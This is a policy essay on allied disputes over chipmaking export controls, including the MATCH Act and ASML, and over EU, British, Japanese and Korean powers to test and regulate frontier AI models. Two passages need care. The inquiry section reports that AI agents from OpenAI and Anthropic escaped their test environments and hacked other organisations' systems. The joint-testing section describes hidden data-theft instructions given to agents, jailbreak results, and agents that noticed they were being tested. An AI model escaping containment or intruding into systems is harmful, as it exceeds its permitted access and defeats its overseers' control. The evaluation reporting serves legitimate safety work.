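China can lower p by punishing suppliers that restrict. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules for immersion machines, Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota worried that Beijing would cut off minerals that carmakers need. Japan had reason to take the threat seriously, since Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped for about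 two months in 2010 during a dispute over islands.

The Netherlands had a similar experience in 2025, in a dispute about ownership rather than exports. That September its government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of the company's chips. The chips are simple and cheap, but cars need them, and several European carmakers warned they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began letting some shipments through.

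In October 2025 China adopted the American method of controlling exports by foreign companies. It announced that they would need a Chinese licence to ship some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, including shipments between two other countries. Beijing suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with Washington. If Beijing reinstates it, allied toolmakers may need permission from both governments to export the same machine.

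Retaliation often hurts companies that don't profit from selling chipmaking tools. Toyota and the European carmakers earn nothing from lithography, but their governments have to consider their losses. Beijing can also weaken a joint ban by changing just one supplier's mind. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had publicly called the newest American proposals a threat to global supply chains (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

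### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. As introduced, it would control two things:

- **Tools for China as a whole.** The bill covers equipment that China can't yet make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It names all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance. It also names tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through a chip, which manufacturers need in order to stack high-bandwidth memory.
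- **Supplies and services for particular factories.** No controlled item or service could go to a Chinese plant making advanced chips, or to any plant of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese toolmakers' plants are covered too. "Servicing" includes repairs, training and remote software updates.

The bill would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, which matters to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in such factories. An early amendment dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

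American officials would start talks with allied governments immediately. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted controls with the same practical effect, or list those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

The United States would then have to apply its own controls to exports by companies from the listed countries. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines, since the bill covers any foreign product with any controlled American content. It could also restrict how foreign companies use essential American components. ASML is exposed to this because it makes the light sources for its deep ultraviolet machines in San Diego. If an ally later adopted matching rules, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them if the ally weakened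 its rules. The law would expire after five years.

The terms have changed between versions. A June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have given allies a 240-day deadline and replaced automatic refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal. It would also have required the Bureau of Industry and Security to send the heads of foreign toolmakers "is informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received that month. News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

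### The sponsors' case

The sponsors start from the military uses of AI. Their bill says that advanced computing is transforming the balance of power and that controls on chipmaking tools are one of the most effective American defences. It names Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and others as especially important to Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian industry serve the armed forces. A statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead Republican sponsor in the Senate, calls the tools themselves dual-use and says they support China's military modernisation.

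Supporters of a US bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment argue that the present controls have a loophole only allies can close. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls it the "allied gap". American companies cannot sell or service certain tools at certain Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies can. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by his office, Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House version, describes these differences as open back doors. Chinese toolmakers also benefit, because they can build their own machines with allied parts and may eventually need no imports.

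The MATCH Act's sponsors also want fairer competition for American industry. Under uneven rules, American toolmakers lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors, who can spend the extra income on research. The sponsors want the next decade of growth in chipmaking, with its jobs, to take place in the United States and allied countries. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the press release for the Senate version, presents a strategy aligned with allies as key to protecting America's technological advantages.

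Finally, the sponsors can say that they put diplomacy first, because allies would have months to write their own rules. American controls would apply only to allies that didn't, and Washington could remove them once an ally complied. In the model, this gives suppliers a way to leave the "none restrict" outcome. Each would know that the others had to stop selling on the same date, so none would have to go first.

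There is a strong case that the controls could limit China's production of advanced chips. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on immersion machines that it bought legally but that need constant maintenance. The bill would also cut off the tools and engineers that CXMT needs to make more high-bandwidth memory, whose supply is the main limit on Huawei's output.

Washington also has a commercial motive. The June version would bar officials from using the waiver in ways that harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. An ally could reasonably conclude from that clause that Washington was protecting companies like Applied Materials as well as the balance of power.

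### The Dutch and European objections

Dutch ministers had been to Washington twice about the bill by late June, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch ministers have expressed the same position to Western reporters. On 27 November, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial parts.

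The dispute spread to other EU countries on 30 November, when Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised it with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Germany also has a stake because the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers. Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European companies.

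Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and had no leakage. This doesn't answer the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales and repairs that European law allows. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His claim that the bill is unnecessary is hard to reconcile with SMIC's record on older Dutch machines, unless one thinks the remaining sales matter little or stopping them would backfire.

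The second argument comes from ASML, whose finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reports. ASML has a financial interest here, since it would keep the revenue from those sales if Congress didn't limit them. Like the similar argument about Huawei's chips, this one has some force, because a protected home market would give Chinese toolmakers customers they now lose to ASML. But the bill would also deprive those toolmakers of foreign parts.

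Estimates of that revenue vary. China provided nearly a third of ASML's sales in 2025 according to Stanciuc, and about a fifth according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), perhaps because the figures cover different periods. The research firm Morningstar put the Chinese sales at risk at €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15% to 21% of ASML's €32.7 billion in 2025 sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. Morningstar added that demand was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of these machines to other customers. If so, the lost profit, which r measures, would be much smaller than the lost sales while the AI chip boom lasts. Servicing income is harder to replace because the machines are already in China.

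The Dutch government probably objects to the MATCH Act for more than financial reasons, since it has restricted ASML's exports several times, at some cost, when it could make the decision itself. Under the act, it could still write the rules, but only if they had the same effect as Washington's.

### The route through the defence bill

The sponsors tried to pass the bill by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, senior senators prepared to add it to their version, along with two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In late August, the White House and the technology industry still opposed all three bills, while the conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation pressed House leaders to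 keep them (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

Support grew in November after the reports about Nvidia's chief executive and smuggled chips. Those reports concerned finished servers, not Dutch or Japanese chipmaking tools, but they made it harder for members of Congress to vote against any restriction on China. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

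The Dutch government's main priority was to detach the MATCH Act from the defence budget, since a president rarely vetoes one over a single provision. It had some reason for hope on the morning of 8 December, when IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and would probably slip into 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. That evening, the negotiated text came out with all three bills in it, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by AIAIAI.FYI.

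The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, followed by final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which summarises the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. Sjoerdsma was flying to Washington for two days of talks. As of 9 December, the MATCH Act was not law.

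If the final version keeps the 150 days and the president signs it before the new year, allies will have until late May 2027 at the latest, or late August with the full extension. The Dutch government has said it would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

If the law enabled Washington to stop ASML's sales, the company would lose them whether or not the Dutch government agreed to a ban, so refusing would no longer save any profit. Agreeing would avoid American jurisdiction, but Beijing would then hold the Dutch government responsible. A cautious government might prefer to refuse, let Washington impose the ban, and tell Beijing that it had no choice.

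The EU could also resist, as Britain and France did in 1982. It has a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and it could add the MATCH Act to the laws covered. ASML would then have to break either European or American law, and it can't easily replace the light sources it gets from San Diego. European companies in a similar position over Iran mostly obeyed Washington. The MATCH Act would therefore probably stop many of the sales it targets, but enforcement would be much harder without Dutch and Japanese customs officers, who know what their countries' companies ship and have no duty to enforce American law.

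## Why allies disagree over rules and safety testing for AI

The US government wants its allies to adopt stricter export rules, and they complain that it is dictating their policy. But the US government itself complains of interference over AI safety, because the European Union has binding rules for the companies that develop frontier models, and most of those companies are American. Britain, Japan and South Korea ask less of developers than the EU does.

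### What common rules would achieve

A company that sells AI over the internet can avoid a country's strict rules by launching there late or not at all, so laxer neighbours get the product first. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. If all the allies required the same tests, none could attract business by requiring less.

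Shared rules would also reduce duplicated work for developers. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶, so a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 would fall under the European rule but not the Korean one. Deadlines for reporting incidents differ too. The EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which is between New York's and California's deadlines for safety incidents.

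Regulators would learn more from each test if they shared their findings, since a flaw that British evaluators find in a model is also in the model that people use in Tokyo. *The Architecture of Trust* (Kucik and Botting, 2026), an essay on cooperation between democracies, warns that conflicting standards would duplicate costs and weaken allied companies against Chinese ones.

If common rules were badly designed, no ally would have a different system to compare them with. Common rules are also hard to agree on, because each government would like them to resemble its own, and the existing rules differ so much.

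### What each ally can demand of an American developer

| | EU | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Compulsory | By agreement | Companies should cooperate, without penalties | Developers of the largest models must report their risk assessments |
| Access to test a model | Compulsory, and can include the weights | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to stop a model | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | Can order a company to stop breaking the law |
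| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office rather than through 27 national regulators. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. A fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

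Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can get access to a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company doesn't learn how officials tested its model. In urgent cases where the developer appears to have broken the rules, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

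In practice the AI Office starts with technical dialogue with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its first tool of choice. The office is also small, and only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and that they don't have to disclose those choices. More access wouldn't solve this problem, because an official with a copy of the weights would still need a standard to judge them by.

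Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each signed agreements to cooperate with the British government, but these are not binding, so Britain had no rule to invoke when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. British testers depend on the goodwill of the company and of the American government, since the White House briefly asked for models to be withheld from them.

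Japan's AI law of 2025 is meant mainly to promote the technology. The government can investigate harm and advise companies, but it can't fine them for ignoring the advice. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has stricter requirements. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative, and developers of the biggest models must assess and manage their risks. But the government said it wouldn't impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer.

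American companies have accepted a good deal of the European system. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. OpenAI says it publishes summaries of its training data to comply with the law, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), and Anthropic plans a tool that detects its watermarked text. These duties are fairly easy to meet. A demand for a company's model weights would be a harder test of its willingness to comply.

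### American objections and trade threats

American officials say that European digital rules fall mainly on American companies. In practice they do, because few European technology companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties, though the French developer Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Vice President JD Vance raised another objection at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

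The administration has backed these objections with threats:

- In August 2025, four days after the EU and the United States published their joint trade statement, President Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes or regulations with new tariffs and limits on chip exports.
- In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US trade representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.
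- Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted that law, from entering the United States.

These threats all came before the EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models, but they are still a reasonable guide to how Washington might react to a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. The threat to withhold chips is especially awkward for Europe, which would need those chips to develop its own models.

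The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and migration, to December 2027 and August 2028. American pressure may have contributed, but many European companies also wanted the delay. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a chapter of the Atlantic Council commission's report, describes a wider shift among American allies from new regulation towards economic growth. The European Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect on schedule.

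Washington could also reasonably object that each additional office with access to a model's weights is another place from which China might steal them. The Commission can switch off logs that would normally help a company notice the theft. It has a good reason for this power, since a developer that saw the test questions in the logs could train its next model to pass them. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own machines would reduce the risk of theft, but officials would then have to trust the company not to watch the tests.

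### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. On 9 October it convened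 a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss of control over AI models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

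Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers what happened, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that argument is weaker if the companies meant to test in a closed environment and failed to keep the agent inside. It could also answer that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. This fits better with the view of Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI seems to have taken the law seriously in this case, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that it notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

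Both companies reportedly hold models far more powerful than those they sell. If the exemption covers everything before release, the strongest regulator among the allies has no power over the most capable models until their developers choose to offer them in Europe.

The case could also be slow. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened now would end in late 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. Yet Christoph argues that opening cases promptly made other platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office can also make a developer's promise to reduce a risk legally binding, which would probably do more for safety than a late fine.

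### Why a dependent state hesitates to block a model

Blocking an American model would harm Europe as much as losing it to an American suspension, and the harm would be far greater if Europe had no good substitute. The European Commission should block a model only if doing so would prevent more harm than it would cause. Developers can make the same calculation, so the Commission's threat to block a model is less credible when Europe has no substitute.

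Competition between American companies makes it easier for the Commission to block a model. If it blocked one of Anthropic's, a European hospital could probably switch to one from OpenAI or Google with little disruption. Competition helps less when several developers have the same fault, and the Commission is now questioning two of the three leading ones. It also helps less if Washington retaliates against Europe as a whole.

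Fines are easier to threaten because they don't deprive Europeans of anything. But they take money from American companies, which gives the US government a direct reason to object. Much of the harm from European enforcement falls on the United States, through lower profits and perhaps slower progress against China, yet the US has no say in the decision. American users might benefit from a safer model too, since developers usually sell the same one everywhere, but that benefit is less visible than a fine of several billion euros.

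The June suspension shows that the US government will accept heavy restrictions on its AI companies when it imposes them itself. Like the Dutch government with ASML, it has restricted its own leading company but objects when a foreign government tries to do so.

Kucik and Botting argue that countries often say "sovereignty" when they mean something narrower, such as being able to inspect a system or leave a supplier. The AI Act gives the EU a legal right to inspect, but it doesn't give European customers a good model to switch to. Having one would make a threat to block more believable.

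### The network of testing institutes

Cooperation on testing methods avoids many of these disputes because it doesn't require any government to restrict a company. The main forum, a network of public bodies that evaluate AI, first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their own names.

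The United States stayed in the international network for AI measurement and evaluation. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to counter authoritarian influence. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and they completed their first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026.

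NAAIMES's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose an existing test, get a model's best performance and check the scoring. This should make results from different countries easier to compare. But it leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. NAAIMES's members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

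### What the joint tests found

The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third on AI agents. The second covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, many designed to draw out harmful answers, and had people check the responses (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

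This is useful to countries whose citizens use models that developers test mostly in English, but the members did not share the work equally. Singapore ran the tests and led the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya, which checked the Kiswahili answers, did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

In the third exercise, the institutes gave two models simulated tools, such as email and payment systems, and tested them in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or left room for a careless mistake. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The best scores in some parts of the earlier exercise were about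 99%.

An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools, so the low pass rates don't mean that most failures involved dangerous actions. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Each result also came from a single run.

The findings about method are more reliable. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In at least seven of the English tasks, an agent appeared to notice that it was in a simulation. An evaluator who relied on AI judges in an obviously artificial setting could easily overestimate an agent's safety.

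Neither report lists the United States as a participant, although the cybersecurity part of the third exercise used CAISI's software. Both reports also anonymize the models' scores. Anonymity makes it easier for governments to take part, but customers and regulators can't use the scores to decide whether to trust a particular model.

### Summits and testing compared

Political agreement has been less consistent. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. More than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it relied on voluntary measures. At that summit, Michael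 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the American AI export programme and said the United States rejected global governance of AI.

The G7's agreement at Evian on common methods for assessing models was more practical and close to the work the network already does. But it didn't commit any member to requiring a test before release.

Cooperation on technical testing has lasted better than political agreement. The network has kept meeting and publishing through a change of American president, a change of name and several trade disputes, partly because its members ask little of one another. They can agree on how to score a test even if they disagree about what should happen to a model that fails it.

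Access to unreleased American models has been much less stable, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. One of the most detailed joint evaluations of 2026, by AISI and CAISI, was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that neither government had a commercial reason to protect. Scott and Pan want the United States and Britain to share the results of their advanced evaluations with other countries. Sharing bad results for an unreleased American model would require Washington to let foreign governments see a weakness in one of its leading companies before the public did.

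## What allies can do without guaranteed American access

Allies can test and regulate American models only while they have access to them, and since the June 2026 suspension none can be sure of that access. Most are middle powers, states with economic or technical weight but no frontier developer to match those of the United States or China. They could build their own models, alone or together, or use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain for access. They could also keep buying American models and prepare for interruptions.

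### Four possible futures

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the right choice depends on how fast frontier models improve and on how far the leading models are ahead of cheap substitutes, a distance they call the "frontier premium". Combining the two variables gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
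| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States can't easily do without |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Secure a dependable place in the top tier of customers |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around cheap models |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put AI to use in industries where the country is already strong |

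The first strategy is Winter-Levy's advice. The other three rows are inferences from the scenarios' names and the two variables. In Chokepoint World, developers have learned to block distillation, export controls have held China back, and American security agencies keep the best models from most foreigners.

Progress is fast now, but the size of the premium is harder to judge. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months this year, and the same lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag is a gap of seven points, and at twice that pace it would be 14. So fast progress tends to create a large premium unless the followers speed up too.

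Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, said in an interview with Tom Reed that the importance of a few months' delay depends on how quickly discoveries become products. If an American company's AI finds a better material in March and a European company's finds it in June, the delay hardly matters when any product takes 24 months to reach the market. It matters much more if AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, because the leader starts each new round of improvement earlier.

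### National models

Developing a model at home is the cheapest way for an ally to get one that no foreign government can withdraw. France's Mistral is the best-known developer outside the United States and China. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, and that December it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia chips, while a frontier project uses tens or hundreds of thousands.

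South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to build AI models with at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's government planned in late 2025 to spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years on domestic AI, with SoftBank among the companies involved. Canada has Cohere, which sells models to businesses and governments.

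None of these countries has a model at the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that Mistral and Cohere have not come close to parity, and that top researchers no longer believe they will. In an earlier essay, Leicht doubts that such companies can keep up for long. A follower's costs rise with the leader's, but most of the revenue may go to whoever has the best model.

He is more worried that governments, to protect these companies, might force hospitals and ministries to buy a worse product, or delay better plans because the national project keeps reporting progress. For example, he says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to get a home-grown video service to work, then give up and telephone.

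A weaker model is still useful as a fallback, and Leicht suggests that European allies could jointly keep Mistral going for that purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so the main benefit of a country's own developer is probably its engineers. They can repair and retrain a model, and the country will still have them if foreign companies stop publishing their weights.

### A pooled frontier developer

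*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that middle powers could reach the frontier if they pooled their resources. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and researchers at Oxford. The paper's economic argument is that the cost of using a model grows with the number of users but the cost of developing it does not, so ten countries can split the cost of developing one model.

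The blueprint projects these costs for one leading training run and one leading computing cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These sums look affordable. The EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including funds for five "gigafactories", each planned to have over 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. But the projections only extend past trends, and the blueprint includes a note of caution about them. Its notes also cite Amodei, who expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the figure in the table.

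The allies would start with far less computing power than the United States. In the data the blueprint uses, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, nearly 14 times the 79,000 held by the other G7 countries combined. If those countries pooled their chips and shared in the world's progress in methods, the formula used to estimate China's lag from its compute gap would put them about a year behind. Several American developers split the US total, which would help a single pooled project compete, but its members couldn't give it every chip they own.

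The talent figure is less encouraging than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. This counts, for example, a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California as potential Canadian talent. Citations also reflect past research, which takes different skills from running an enormous training project. The blueprint suggests that good salaries and a responsible mission could bring many of these people home.

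Leicht's estimate is far higher, at roughly $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would pay for some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and secure data centres to house them. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, slightly more than the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Another $25 billion or so would buy around half of the middle powers' existing AI companies. Leicht says his hardware numbers could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

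The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different costs. Beyond a single training run, a developer that stays at the frontier needs chips for thousands of experiments and for the coding agents that do much of its research. The five gigafactories would supply about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary. His figure is the better guide to the cost of reaching the frontier and staying there, while the sums in the blueprint might pay for one respectable model.

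Whether $500 billion is too much depends on the frontier premium. Leicht's most likely founders, the EU, Canada and Australia, produce about $25 trillion a year together, so spending $125 billion a year on the project would take 0.5% of their output. Suppose that staying at the frontier continues to cost that much, and that losing American access and using the best substitute instead would cost them 2% of output a year. The project is then worth its cost if the chance of being without access in a given year is above 25%, or above 50% if the project has only an even chance of success. If substitutes are so good that losing access costs just 0.5% of output, the project breaks even only when both the loss of access and the project's success are certain. Revenue and extra bargaining power would lower these thresholds.

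### Why pooled projects arrive late

The blueprint cites Airbus and ITER, the fusion experiment, among its precedents, and both were slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. Airbus started in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because an aircraft design can sell for decades, but an AI model that would have led in 2026 will be ordinary in 2028.

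The blueprint acknowledges that these precedents would need major changes to keep pace with AI. It proposes a few core research sites instead of one in every country, and managers who don't need every government's consent for each decision. Leicht goes further and wants something like a private company, with a senior official from each member state to deal with the politics. He also notes that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months of losing Russian supplies in 2022. But Germany could make that decision alone, and the technology was already familiar.

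Delay raises the cost. In the blueprint's projection, a training run planned for 2026 costs nearly six times as much by 2028. Leicht told Reed that every six months of waiting would add about $100 billion to his estimate.

The American reaction might be a bigger problem than the money. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. It could also raise tariffs on unrelated goods or share less intelligence with European governments that need it for Ukraine. Leicht also expects the United States to tempt members away, for example by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. To keep members in, he proposes that they commit most of their money at the start and lose their stake if they leave.

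He thinks the project probably won't happen. He doubts that any treasury would now pay for a venture with powerful enemies and no clear customers. But he still sees no other real protection for countries that both expect frontier AI to matter enormously and distrust Washington.

### Bargaining with chokepoints

A cheaper idea is to make the United States need its allies as much as they need its models. In *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj proposes that middle powers pool what they already have and negotiate together for guaranteed access to frontier models. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, Japan its chipmaking tools, and Canada and Norway their energy. If the coalition held, it would save $500 billion, and if it fell apart, its members would have learned at little expense that a joint developer would have failed too.

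According to the same essay, ASML is Europe's strongest chokepoint but has given the Dutch almost no leverage so far. It has mostly attracted American pressure, because Washington can respond through trade, finance or defence, where the Netherlands is weaker. The pending MATCH Act is another example of this pressure. ASML also relies on light sources from San Diego.

Chokepoints also differ in how quickly they work. If the Dutch government stopped exports of new lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and AI developers might not notice for a year or more. Stopping repairs to existing machines would have an effect sooner. A South Korean halt to memory exports would probably work faster still, since every new AI chip needs memory and manufacturers hold limited stocks. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, and Micron, an American company,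 would readily take its memory makers' customers. Carrying out either country's threat would also hurt TSMC and the allies' own chip buyers before it changed a decision in Washington.

Using a chokepoint also encourages the other side to find other suppliers. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, the Koreans built up their own suppliers, as Bennett School (2026) recounts. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is much harder to copy than a chemical, so the Dutch could probably make their threat more than once.

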